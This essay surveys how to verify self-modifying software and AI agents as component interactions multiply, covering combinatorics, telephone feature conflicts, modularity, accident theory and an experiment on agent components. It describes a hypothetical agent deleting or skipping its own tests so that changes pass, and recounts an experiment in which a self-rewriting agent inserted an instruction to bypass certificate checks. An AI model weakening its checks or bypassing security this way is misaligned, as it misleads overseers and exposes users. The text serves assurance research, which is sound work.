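# Verifying Software That Changes Itself as Component Interactions Multiply

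## Self-modifying software and what it means to verify it

Self-modifying software makes lasting changes to its own code, parameters, memory, tools or rules as it runs, and these change how it behaves afterwards. One example is an adaptive flight controller that keeps retuning how hard it moves the rudder. Another is an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps) that saves a note after a failed job and loads it before the next one. This definition is broader than the older notion of self-modifying code, in which a program overwrites its own machine instructions as it runs, but it excludes temporary changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a temporary adjustment to a coding agent, such as a reminder to run the tests before one particular submission, from a change to the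 agent itself, such as the same reminder saved in its standing instructions.

To verify a system is to show that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Engineers usually verify one fixed version of a program, then ship it. Self-modifying software soon differs from the version they checked, and each new part has to work with all the old ones. Much of the difficulty comes from these combinations. Technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger described the general problem in a 2015 blog post: flexible software makes it hard to anticipate and test every interaction between components, and a rare set of interactions can compromise the whole system even when each component is highly reliable.

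A component is a part of the system that can change separately, such as a module, tool or prompt. An interaction is behaviour that appears only when two or more components are present together (a t-way interaction needs t of them). A configuration is a specific choice of components and their versions.

### What can change

A hypothetical software-maintenance agent looks after a code library. It reads bug reports, writes patches, upgrades the packages the library depends on, and submits the results. The agent has 20 components and may revise any of them, including its own tests.

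| Layer | Components | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2: notes on past repairs, notes on the library's layout | Adds a note that the date parser fails on leap years |
| Prompts (standing instructions to the model) | 3: for diagnosing, patching and reviewing | Adds a line about running tests before submitting |
| Skills (saved procedures for recurring jobs) | 6: among them one for upgrading the database | Reorders the upgrade steps |
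| Tools | 4: code search, editor, package installer, test runner | Skips any test that takes longer than 60 seconds |
| Program code | 2: the job scheduler, the module that assembles the model's input | Drops old messages to save space |
| Model weights (the numbers that training sets) | 1: the language model | Trains the model further on the agent's own successful repairs |
| Making and judging changes | 2: the routine that proposes changes, the agent's own test suite | Deletes a test that fails at random |

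Here is what an interaction looks like in such an agent. The test runner now skips anything over 60 seconds, which is harmless for most jobs. The database skill relies on a single library test that takes 90 seconds. Each component works well without the other's change; together they let a broken database upgrade through, because the one test that would have caught it never ran. (Twenty components already make 190 pairs, before anyone counts versions.)

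The rows are ordered from shallow changes to deep ones. A person can read a new memory note in a few seconds, but nobody can read a weight update, which may change billions of numbers slightly at once. A change in the last row affects how the agent makes and judges all its later changes.

Depth depends on what a component does, though, and the kind of file it sits in is a poor guide. Pu and colleagues make this point with two prompts. An instruction to run tests before submitting a patch steers the agent's work. A rule for choosing which corrected examples go into the next round of training steers how the agent learns, even if it sits in a text file next to the instruction. They write one round of change, number t, as a pair of equations:

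$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

The policy h performs the task and consists of the model and its prompts, memory, skills and tools. B is the set of choices that govern how the policy learns, such as the data-selection rule, and 𝒜 is the learning process under those choices. E is new experience and F is feedback. U is the procedure that revises B, and it appears on both sides of the second equation, so it can produce its own replacement. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems in which U can replace itself. By their definition, an agent that only edits its memory and prompts is self-modifying but not recursive.

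Shallow changes can still do a lot of damage. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another agent and also its own procedure for doing so. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which ordinary checks reject. The rewriting agent responded by adding a one-line standing instruction to bypass certificate verification, a text change at about the most readable layer there is. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless, unrelated tasks, and kept doing so after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

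### One cycle of change

Self-modification normally runs in a loop of four steps: find a weakness, propose a change, evaluate it, and commit it. Pu and colleagues follow a coding agent through this loop, and their example applies to the maintenance agent with little adjustment. The weakness, visible in the agent's records, is that it keeps submitting patches it never ran. The agent proposes a new line for its patching prompt, then tests the revised prompt on held-out jobs, which played no part in writing the revision. If the results are good enough, it commits the change, and all later work uses the new prompt. The weights stay the same, but the agent now runs more tests, so it records a different kind of experience, which later cycles draw on.

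The same weakness could lead to a deeper change. The agent might revise the rule that selects its training examples to include more cases of missed tests. To evaluate that change, it has to run a trial round of training and examine the resulting model. An even deeper change would replace the procedure that adjusts the selection rule, for example by searching over several candidate rules instead of making one adjustment based on failure counts. To evaluate that, the agent has to run whole trial cycles of improvement and judge the models they produce. The evidence takes more work to gather and becomes more indirect as the changes get deeper, even though deeper changes affect more of what the agent does later.

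In all three cases, Pu and colleagues fix the task objective and the acceptance criteria from outside. The 20-component agent lacks that protection. Suppose that in its eighth cycle it deletes a test that fails at random, reasonably enough, because the test wastes time. If the test also sometimes caught a real fault, the agent will judge every change from the ninth cycle onward by a slightly weaker standard, which may itself raise the agent's scores.

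### Verification, validation, testing and assurance

People use these four words loosely. A textbook example cited in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) helps distinguish them. A robot vacuum cleaner's specification is to clean up as much dirt as possible, but the robot can also empty its dirt container. The best way to meet the specification is therefore to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

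Testing means running the robot and measuring what happens. If it is put in ten rooms and passes each time, judged by the weight of what it picks up, that is evidence about those ten rooms and rooms much like them. A proof can cover every room that meets its assumptions, including rooms nobody has tried. Russell and colleagues give the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Systematic testing and proof are both methods of verification, and the dumping robot would pass either one.

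Validation checks whether the specification describes what people want. The robot fails this check because its specification measures the quantity of dirt, while people want a clean floor. The remedy is to require a clean floor instead. Russell and colleagues add that no one can straightforwardly prove validation correct, because "desirable" has no formal definition to prove anything against. A verified robot can also disappoint if φ, the theorem's assumption, is false. For example, the theorem may assume bare floors when the customer has a shaggy rug.

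Assurance, the broadest of the four, is justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use, based on all the available evidence. For the robot, that could include the proof, the ten rooms, an inspection of the floors afterwards and the fact that a small vacuum cleaner can't do much harm. How much evidence is enough depends on the stated use, so what is ample for a living room may be far too little for an operating theatre.

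The specification "all tests pass" has the same flaw as "as much dirt as possible", because the maintenance agent can satisfy it by deleting the tests instead of repairing the library. A better specification would be that the library does what its documentation describes, but somebody would have to write that down precisely, and Russell and colleagues note that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. For some software that doesn't change itself, people have written such specifications and proved that substantial programs meet them. Russell and colleagues give the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification.

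### Gates

A gate is the check that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. It comes between the evaluating and committing steps of the four-step cycle. A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad change and complete if it never rejects a good one. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but getting a useful amount of both is difficult.

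Self-modifying designs differ widely in the evidence they require before accepting a change. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. This makes its changes sound relative to its axioms, but it also rejects any good change it cannot prove useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, dropped the proof requirement and relied on benchmark scores.

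Most practical gates are neither sound nor complete, so a useful measure is the false acceptance rate, the probability that the gate accepts a given bad change. Suppose the maintenance agent proposes 200 changes, of which 40 are bad, and its gate accepts 2 of the bad changes and 144 of the 160 good ones. The false acceptance rate is 2 in 40, or 5%, and about 1.4% of the 146 accepted changes are bad. If 160 of the 200 proposals are bad instead and the gate stays the same, it accepts 8 bad changes and 36 good ones, so about 18% of the accepted changes are bad. The share of accepted changes that are bad therefore depends on the quality of the proposals as well as the gate's error rates, and in a self-modifying system the component that produces the proposals can itself change.

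An automatic gate can judge whether a change is bad only by checking it against the specification. If the specification is "collects the most dirt", a sound gate can still admit the robot that dumps its dirt and collects it again.

### Early statements of the concern

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than the worry about checking them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to a claim about capability that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

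Russell, Dewey and Tegmark included the verification of systems that rewrite or improve themselves, perhaps many times, among the long-term priorities in a general research agenda. Their paper, first published in AI Magazine in 2015, grew out of a conference that year and became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It also describes an obstacle identified in technical work from 2013 and 2014. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system would be inconsistent if it used formal methods in the obvious way to establish the accuracy of a similar system. The same problem arises when a program must prove that its successor reasons correctly. Russell and colleagues said it was not yet clear whether or how this problem could be overcome.

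The US government took up the subject a year later. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan in October 2016. It defines recursive self-improvement as substantial software modifications "made by the software itself, rather than by human programmers", and calls for research on four things:

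- architectures that monitor themselves for consistency with their designers' original goals
- confinement of systems during evaluation
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value
- value frameworks that provably resist self-modification

Elsewhere the plan gives two reasons why AI systems in general are hard to assure. They have too many possible states to examine exhaustively, and if a system learns after deployment, its behaviour may become hard to predict. Both reasons apply more strongly to self-modifying software.

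### How far practice has come

In 2016 all this was considered a long-term concern. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that the AI company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines are in auto-generated files that no person typed.

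The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, agrees that research output has not grown as much as the volume of code. Assuming the new code is as good as the old, Kwa still infers that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, but notes that others at METR disagree.

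None of this makes Claude a self-modifying system in the strict sense. The 80% figure measures only who wrote the code, not who decided it should be written. Anthropic's engineers direct and review the work, and people still choose most of the goals. The division of labour looks similar outside the company. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Merged code is also different from model weights. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is, and for Anthropic the most defensible answer is probably the company and its models together.

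The human share is shrinking, however. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. How much of this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that the leading companies don't share one. Some count any feedback from AI into model development, while others require full autonomy.

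Anthropic's description of how it reviews changes is more telling for verification. Human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The company's existing checks had missed all of those bugs, so they were a hard sample and catching a third is a real gain, but the reviewer would have missed about two thirds of them too.

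Some research systems modify themselves more directly, on a smaller scale. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study yet establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. It identifies the quality of feedback, independent validation, and interactions between updates as the central constraints.

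## How interactions multiply as components are added and changed

Checking a new component against the existing ones takes more work as the system grows, and how fast that work grows depends on which combinations must be checked. For the 20-component maintenance agent, there could be anywhere from 190 to several billion combinations.

### Counting the combinations

Pairs are the simplest case. Each of n components can pair with n − 1 others, and since this counts every pair twice, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for the agent. For groups of a fixed size t, choose the members one at a time, with n options for the first, n − 1 for the next and so on. Then divide by the number of orders in which the same t members could have come up:

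$$\binom{n}{t} = \frac{n!}{t!\,(n-t)!}$$

The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The agent has 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples.

An interaction might need more than three components, though, and nobody knows the limit beforehand. Each component is either in a group or out of it, so n components have 2^n subsets, which is 1,048,576 for the agent's 20 components. Versions multiply in the same way, as do the states a running program can reach. If each component exists in v versions and the system runs one version of each, there are v^n configurations. With three versions of each component, the agent has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion.

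| What is counted | Formula | 20 components | 21 components | 40 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 190 | 210 | 780 |
| Triples | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 1,140 | 1,330 | 9,880 |
| Subsets | 2^n | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 | about 1.1 trillion |
| Configurations, three versions each | 3^n | about 3.5 billion | about 10.5 billion | about 12 billion billion |

A 21st component adds 20 pairs (one with each existing component) and 190 triples (one with each existing pair). It also doubles the number of subsets and triples the number of configurations. Changing an existing component adds fewer configurations, but still many. If one of the 20 components gains a fourth version, that adds 3^19 new configurations, about 1.2 billion. If only pairs matter, the fourth version adds 57 new combinations, one with each of the three versions of the other 19 components.

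The first two rows of the table grow polynomially. For a fixed t, the count rises roughly as n^t, so doubling a large number of components multiplies the pairs by about four and the triples by about eight (4.1 and 8.7 when going from 20 to 40 components). The last two rows grow exponentially, and doubling the number of components squares the count. At one minute per check, the agent's pairs would take just over three hours, its triples 19 hours, its subsets two years, and its configurations about 6,600 years. Real testing needs fewer runs than there are pairs, because one run can exercise many pairs at once. Whether testing can cover the harmful interactions therefore depends largely on whether they usually involve only a few components, which can only be learned by studying how software fails.

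*Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Linux kernel, which has more than 12,000 options that engineers set before building it. If each option is either on or off, there are at least 2^12,000 possible configurations, a number with more than 3,600 digits. A sampling method that aims to cover combinations of six options reduces this to as many as 500,000 configurations, which is still too many for most teams, though it would be possible to work through them.

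The order of changes multiplies the possibilities further, because m changes have m! possible orders, which is 120 for five changes and 3,628,800 for ten. Often the order makes no difference, but it does when one change works on the output of another. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and the forecast never appears.

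### Telephone features that defeat each other

Telephone engineers faced this problem long before software agents existed. In telephony, a feature is an optional function added to the basic call, such as voice mail, and subscribers can combine features more or less as they like. Turner and Magill (2013), in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*, note that engineers may design and test each feature independently, so the features may fail to cooperate. Their example is a subscriber who has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. When a second call arrives during a call, forwarding would send it to a different number, while call waiting would hold it and alert the subscriber, and the software can't do both.

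*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a subtler case. Carol has blocked all calls from Alice, and Bob is forwarding his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call to Carol and replaces Alice's number with Bob's, because Bob is responsible for this leg of the call. Carol's phone rings despite the block because the call appears to come from Bob.

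Both features meet their specifications here. Blocking is supposed to reject calls that carry Alice's number, but this call carries Bob's, and forwarding correctly delivers calls to Bob on to Carol. The fault is the assumption, stated in neither specification, that the number on an incoming call belongs to the caller. An engineer who tests blocking alone will never find this fault, because the assumption is true without forwarding.

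Kästner and colleagues use the WordPress plugins to explain why better specifications are hard to write. If the weather plugin's specification assumes that the plugin receives the original blog post, nobody can safely run another plugin before it. If the specification allows for any earlier change to the post, it can guarantee almost nothing about how the result relates to what the blogger wrote. A useful specification has to allow some earlier changes and rule out others, so the plugin's author has to think about which other plugins might be installed.

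Engineers deal with many such conflicts by adding rules about pairs of features. Lesaint, Mehta and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem*, describe catalogues in which some features must come before others and some may not appear together. For instance, call logging should come before do-not-disturb, which would otherwise stop the call before the log records it. With such rules, a program can check in polynomial time whether any acceptable order exists, without trying all m! orders. If none exists, finding the least that must be given up to restore one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. The rules also cover only conflicts that somebody has already thought of.

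Zave insists that interactions can also be good. A directory that stores nicknames can combine with caller identification to show "Alice" instead of a number. Whether an interaction is a fault may depend on the subscriber's circumstances. Suppose Alice forwards to Bob and Bob forwards to Carol. Calls to Alice should go on to Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk, but not if Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday.

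### Why machine-learned components make it worse

Engineers can check a telephone feature against its description, even if the description is incomplete. Kästner and colleagues argue that components produced by machine learning lack even such a description, because people use machine learning for tasks they can't specify. For example, no rule determines which captions are correct for a photograph. There are only examples of good captions and people who rate new ones, and the raters sometimes disagree.

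Kästner and colleagues illustrate the consequences of component interactions with a captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017. One model lists the objects in a photograph, with a confidence score for each. Another writes 500 plausible sentences from those words without seeing the photograph, and a third picks the sentence that fits best. For a photograph of a teddy bear, the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though there was no computer. The experimenters then corrected the object list by hand, removing the computer and giving full confidence to the objects that were present. The caption got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. Kästner and colleagues suggest that "glasses" may have carried more weight after the correction, and that the sentence-writing model may have treated glasses as more likely on a person than on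 a bear.

By contrast, in a program that computes taxes, fixing a faulty income module may expose an error elsewhere, but that error was already there, and an engineer can find it by checking each module's output against its input. In the captioning system, none of the models was exactly right and none was clearly at fault. Some learned components even compensate for the usual mistakes of the components around them, so removing a mistake can make the system perform worse. Similarly, the maintenance agent might do worse with a better language model if somebody tuned its patching prompt to the old model's usual behaviour.

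Learned components differ from ordinary software in degree. Kästner and colleagues concede that programmers rarely write formal specifications, and often write none. But a programmer can usually say what a module was supposed to do, while for a learned component there may be no answer to that question.

### From possible interactions to harmful ones

The table counts possible configurations, which won't all occur or cause problems. An agent that accepts 200 changes one at a time passes through only 201 configurations, in a single order. The billions of others need checking only if someone wants a guarantee before knowing which path the agent will take.

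Many combinations are also impossible. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy email program with six features: basic mail, signing, encryption and three encryption methods called Caesar, AES and RSA. Six features have 64 subsets, but only eight are valid, because every version must include basic mail, and encryption requires exactly one method.

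Some apparent interactions, moreover, aren't interactions at all. Dubslaff and colleagues adapt a definition that makes the idea precise. Fix t features as on or off and leave the rest open. These settings form a t-way interaction for some effect if two conditions hold:

- at least one valid configuration has these settings, and every valid configuration that has them shows the effect
- no choice of t − 1 settings guarantees the effect

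Suppose the effect is that an attacker needs more than three months to read an email. The single setting "AES on" guarantees this, so the effect doesn't need an interaction. It can look like a two-way interaction because the settings "encryption on" and "Caesar off" together also guarantee it.

Components usually need something that connects them in order to interact. In configurable code, Nguyen and colleagues look for the variables and functions that two features share. In one of their examples, simplified from a real Linux bug, the kernel defines a function only when the option for SPARC processors is off, but other code calls that function when two further options are on. With all three options on, the function is undefined and the kernel won't compile. Features that share no variable or function can't fail in this way, however many of them there are.

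To guess which configurations were faulty, Nguyen and colleagues ranked them by the number of suspicious overlaps they contained, then tested the ranking on a public collection of Linux bugs. A faulty configuration appeared in the top three in 78% of cases, compared with 41% when each new configuration was chosen to differ as much as possible from those already examined, and 26% in random order. The collection contains bugs that people found and reported, so it may under-represent interactions with less visible channels.

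The number of component pairs that interact varies with how much the components share. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examines eight common telephone features, which form 28 pairs. Engineers had specified interactions for 20 of those pairs (71%), and some pairs had several, for a total of 37. Part of the reason is that old telephones could send only a few signals, so a brief press on the hook could mean "start a new call", "add a caller", "switch callers" or "drop the last caller", depending on the features in use. Zave adds that all telephone features modify the same basic service. However, the interactions Griffeth counted were ones that engineers had identified and usually resolved, often by switching one feature off. By contrast, Kästner and colleagues observe that most plugins for systems such as WordPress and the Chrome browser work well together.

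There is no good general figure for how often components interact. The position paper *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* set out to classify real interactions because researchers knew a lot about detecting them but too little about which kinds occur.

### Modules and weak links

If channels determine which components interact, a designer can reduce the number of interactions by limiting the channels. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic account of why this can work. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if it divides into subsystems with strong links inside them and weak, though not negligible, links between them.

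Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After a few hours, every cubicle in a room has nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. The rate r_ij at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j, per degree of difference, is large within a room, small across a room's wall, and zero where two cubicles share no wall. As a result, Simon says, each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, what happens in a room depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough.

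For software, the equivalent of the thermometer is an interface, a narrow agreed channel through which the rest of the system interacts with a module. Suppose the maintenance agent had four modules of five components, and each module affected the others only through a fixed interface. With three versions per component, each module has 3^5 = 243 configurations. An engineer could check each module against its interface in 4 × 243 = 972 checks, plus some for the interfaces themselves. Without the modules, the four counts have to be multiplied instead of added, which gives 243^4, the 3.5 billion configurations from before.

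Simon also argued that complex systems tend to have this form. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts each, and phone calls keep interrupting them. One has to build each watch in one go, because an unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the watchmaker without stable units takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. The modular design also reduces the number of pairs of parts that can interact. A thousand parts make 499,500 pairs, but the modular watch has 111 assemblies of ten pieces, each with 45 internal pairs, for a total of 4,995.

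It isn't clear how far software fits Simon's picture. The scientist Konrad Hinsen has written on a blog that this architecture is uncommon in software and that today's development tools don't seem to support it. Paul Cilliers, a complexity theorist, raised a more general objection in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper. He thought it "a little optimistic" to treat the links that cut across modules as minor, since they are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. Links can also run outside the code. Kästner and colleagues describe a house with separate controllers for the heater, the ceiling fan and the windows. The three programs can be linked without exchanging messages, because warm air from the heater passes the fan and leaves through the open window.

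Simon's example of a building with imperfectly insulated rooms shows how weak interactions add up over time. An hour-long test would find the rooms' temperatures independent, but a week later they would all be the same. A system that keeps changing itself runs for a long time, so a short test can miss interactions between its components that matter later.

Most parts of an economy deal mainly with a few other parts, but Simon noted that household consumption is a further exception, with strong links to nearly all of them, so the theory needs adjusting to account for it. The language model plays a similar role in the maintenance agent. Prompts, notes and skills may sit in separate files, but they all act through the same model, and often through the same stretch of input text. The agent's parts are therefore probably less isolated from one another than its file structure suggests.

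Designers can also prepare for interactions they haven't identified. Kästner and colleagues describe self-driving cars in which cruise control, emergency braking and the map may each produce a different target speed. A simple rule is to use the lowest. This resolves every conflict about speed in a safe direction, even those nobody foresaw, but designers have to know which direction is safe, and that varies by problem.

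### Tight coupling and accidents

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his 1984 theory of accidents in complex systems, the sociologist Charles Perrow traces the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

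Perrow argued that two properties together make such accidents unavoidable in the long run. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that designers and operators didn't anticipate. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack, so the effects spread before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails the reason is usually plain. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher is absent, someone finds a substitute. Perrow worried about systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, and thought society should abandon or drastically redesign those that could kill hundreds of people at once.

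In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argues that added warnings and safety devices increase complexity and so can create new kinds of accident. A safeguard is itself a component, so adding one to a system of 20 components creates 20 new pairs that could interact. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

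Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell the Fermi case and accept what it shows about redundant safety devices, but they find Perrow too pessimistic because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its links, and these measures often reduce complexity. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, dividing the airspace into sectors with controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. This fits well with Simon and largely with Perrow, who grants that system accidents are rare, that ordinary component failures cause far more accidents, and that most systems become simpler or looser over time.

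Perrow studied combinations of failures, but Dulac and colleagues point out that an accident can also happen when every part works as intended. This correction matters more for software. The maintenance agent's test runner worked as intended when it skipped a 90-second test, and so did the database skill. Two saved skills can also be safe separately but unsafe together. A check that looks only for broken parts will miss all of these cases.

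Builders' choices affect how tightly coupled such an agent is. If it commits each change immediately and builds the next one on top, a bad interaction spreads quickly. A waiting period and an easy way to undo changes would give it some of the slack that air traffic controllers have.

### All 32 combinations of five agent components

Most experiments on language-model agents remove one component at a time, which can't reveal effects that depend on several others. To test whether components interfere with each other, Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran every combination of five common ones: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning (a fixed format for each step of thought) and reflection (self-checking after each step). Each was a short block of text in the model's instructions. Five components have 2^5 = 32 subsets, few enough to test them all.

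Liu used two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require the agent to combine facts from several sources, and Liu scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. Each run had 100 questions, with up to four reasoning steps per question. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. Liu also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, two small Qwen models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of more than 32,000 evaluations.

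| Model and task | Best subset | Its score | All five | Lead of best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA (ten runs) | Tool use alone | 0.233 | 0.177 | 32% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | Tool use, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.43 | 0.24 | 79% |
| Qwen 3B, HotpotQA | Tool use alone | 0.226 | 0.161 | 40% |
| Qwen 7B, HotpotQA | Tool use alone | 0.233 | 0.218 | 7% |
| Llama 70B, HotpotQA | Tool use, reflection | 0.441 | 0.372 | 19% |
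| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | No clear best; tool use alone shown | 0.396 | 0.398 | None |

Liu's conclusion that in every setting some smaller set of components matches or beats all five is weaker than it sounds, because the highest of up to 31 noisy scores will usually beat one fixed score even when all the combinations are equally good. The ten repeated runs on Llama 8B are the best protection against this problem. Tool use alone beat all five components in eight of the ten, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time (p = 0.023), and the difference remains barely significant without the run in which Liu first noticed it (p = 0.046). All ten larger combinations that Liu repeated had lower averages than tool use alone, six of them significantly so before correction for multiple comparisons. Extra components therefore did reduce performance for this small model on this task.

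Liu examined 19 questions that the agent answered well with tools alone but failed with all five components. No single component was responsible for these failures. When one component was added to tools, the agent failed 84% of the questions with planning, 68% with memory, 68% with reflection, and 58% with structured reasoning. On 13 of the 19 questions, at least one component caused a failure when added and at least one other did not.

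The effect faded in stronger models. Adding reflection to tool use improved results on Llama 70B, although it had hurt them on the 8B model, and the remaining gap between the best subset and all five components wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). On Claude Haiku 4.5, scores hardly changed between one component and five, except that a combination with memory scored about 5% lower, which also wasn't significant. These models differ in training as well as size, and Liu tested none of the largest models, so the trend is suggestive at best. It fits the idea that more capable models are better at ignoring unnecessary instructions.

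Liu then asked whether the 32 scores on HotpotQA needed interactions to explain them. The simplest model gives each component a fixed effect and adds these up:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3 + b_4 x_4 + b_5 x_5$$

Here b_0 is the score with no components, x_1 is 1 if the first component is present and 0 if it is absent, and b_1 is that component's effect. The x and b for each of the other four components are defined the same way. A richer model adds a term for each of the ten pairs. The term for the first two components is b_12 x_1 x_2, which affects the score only when both are present.

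The additive model accounts for 91.6% of the variation in the scores and the pairwise model for 93.7%, but the additive model does better on the more important test, predicting scores it wasn't fitted to. When Liu left out each score in turn and predicted it from the other 31, the additive model explained 87% of the variation and the pairwise model only 75%. Liu infers that each component has a roughly constant effect, and that builders can judge components one by one.

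The data don't quite support this conclusion, which would be very good news for anyone who has to verify such systems. Whether the agent had tools accounts for about 86% of the variation by itself, leaving only about 14% for everything else, so any model that includes tool use will look excellent. The tool instructions also contained the format for submitting an answer, and agents without them averaged 0.043. The pairwise model has to estimate 16 numbers from 32 noisy scores, so it could predict worse either because pair effects are absent or because there is too little data to measure them.

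Liu also reports effects that change sign, which an additive model rules out. In one run on Llama 8B, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.068, while adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised it by 0.094. Much of this may be noise. The four-component combination scored 0.254 in that run, third best of all 32, but averaged 0.170 over ten runs, the lowest of the eleven averages Liu lists. A smaller interaction still appears in the ten-run averages. Adding reflection to tool use alone lowered the average from 0.233 to 0.193, but with structured reasoning already present it made almost no difference (0.215 against 0.220). So 32 scores are enough to show that adding components can hurt, and roughly what each one does on average, but not to establish or rule out any particular interaction among three or four components.

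In Liu's GSM8K results, a builder who starts from tool use and adds only what helps can reach the best combination. Adding reflection to tool use raised the score to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 0.43. These scores contradict Liu's claim that such a builder would get stuck at 0.22. This matters for systems that improve themselves one accepted change at a time.

The order and wording of the instructions also affected scores. In a small trial of five orderings, the best arrangement of the instructions for planning and tool use scored 62% higher than the worst. Liu also rewrote the instructions in three styles with the same meaning. Tool use alone beat all five components together by 3% to 20% in each style, but the ranking of the combinations changed considerably between styles. Five components can be combined in 32 ways, or 326 if order counts. Applying Liu's basic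 design to the 20-component agent, with 100 questions per subset, would require about 105 million answers for one model, one wording and one order.

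## How a system's own changes create untested combinations and inputs

An agent that changes itself one step at a time reaches only a small fraction of its possible configurations, but nearly every one it reaches is new. These new configurations can cause problems in two ways. A component that passed its own check may start working with others it was never checked with. The agent may also reuse something it produced earlier, such as a note or a saved skill, as an input that its designers never thought to test.

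### Parts that pass alone

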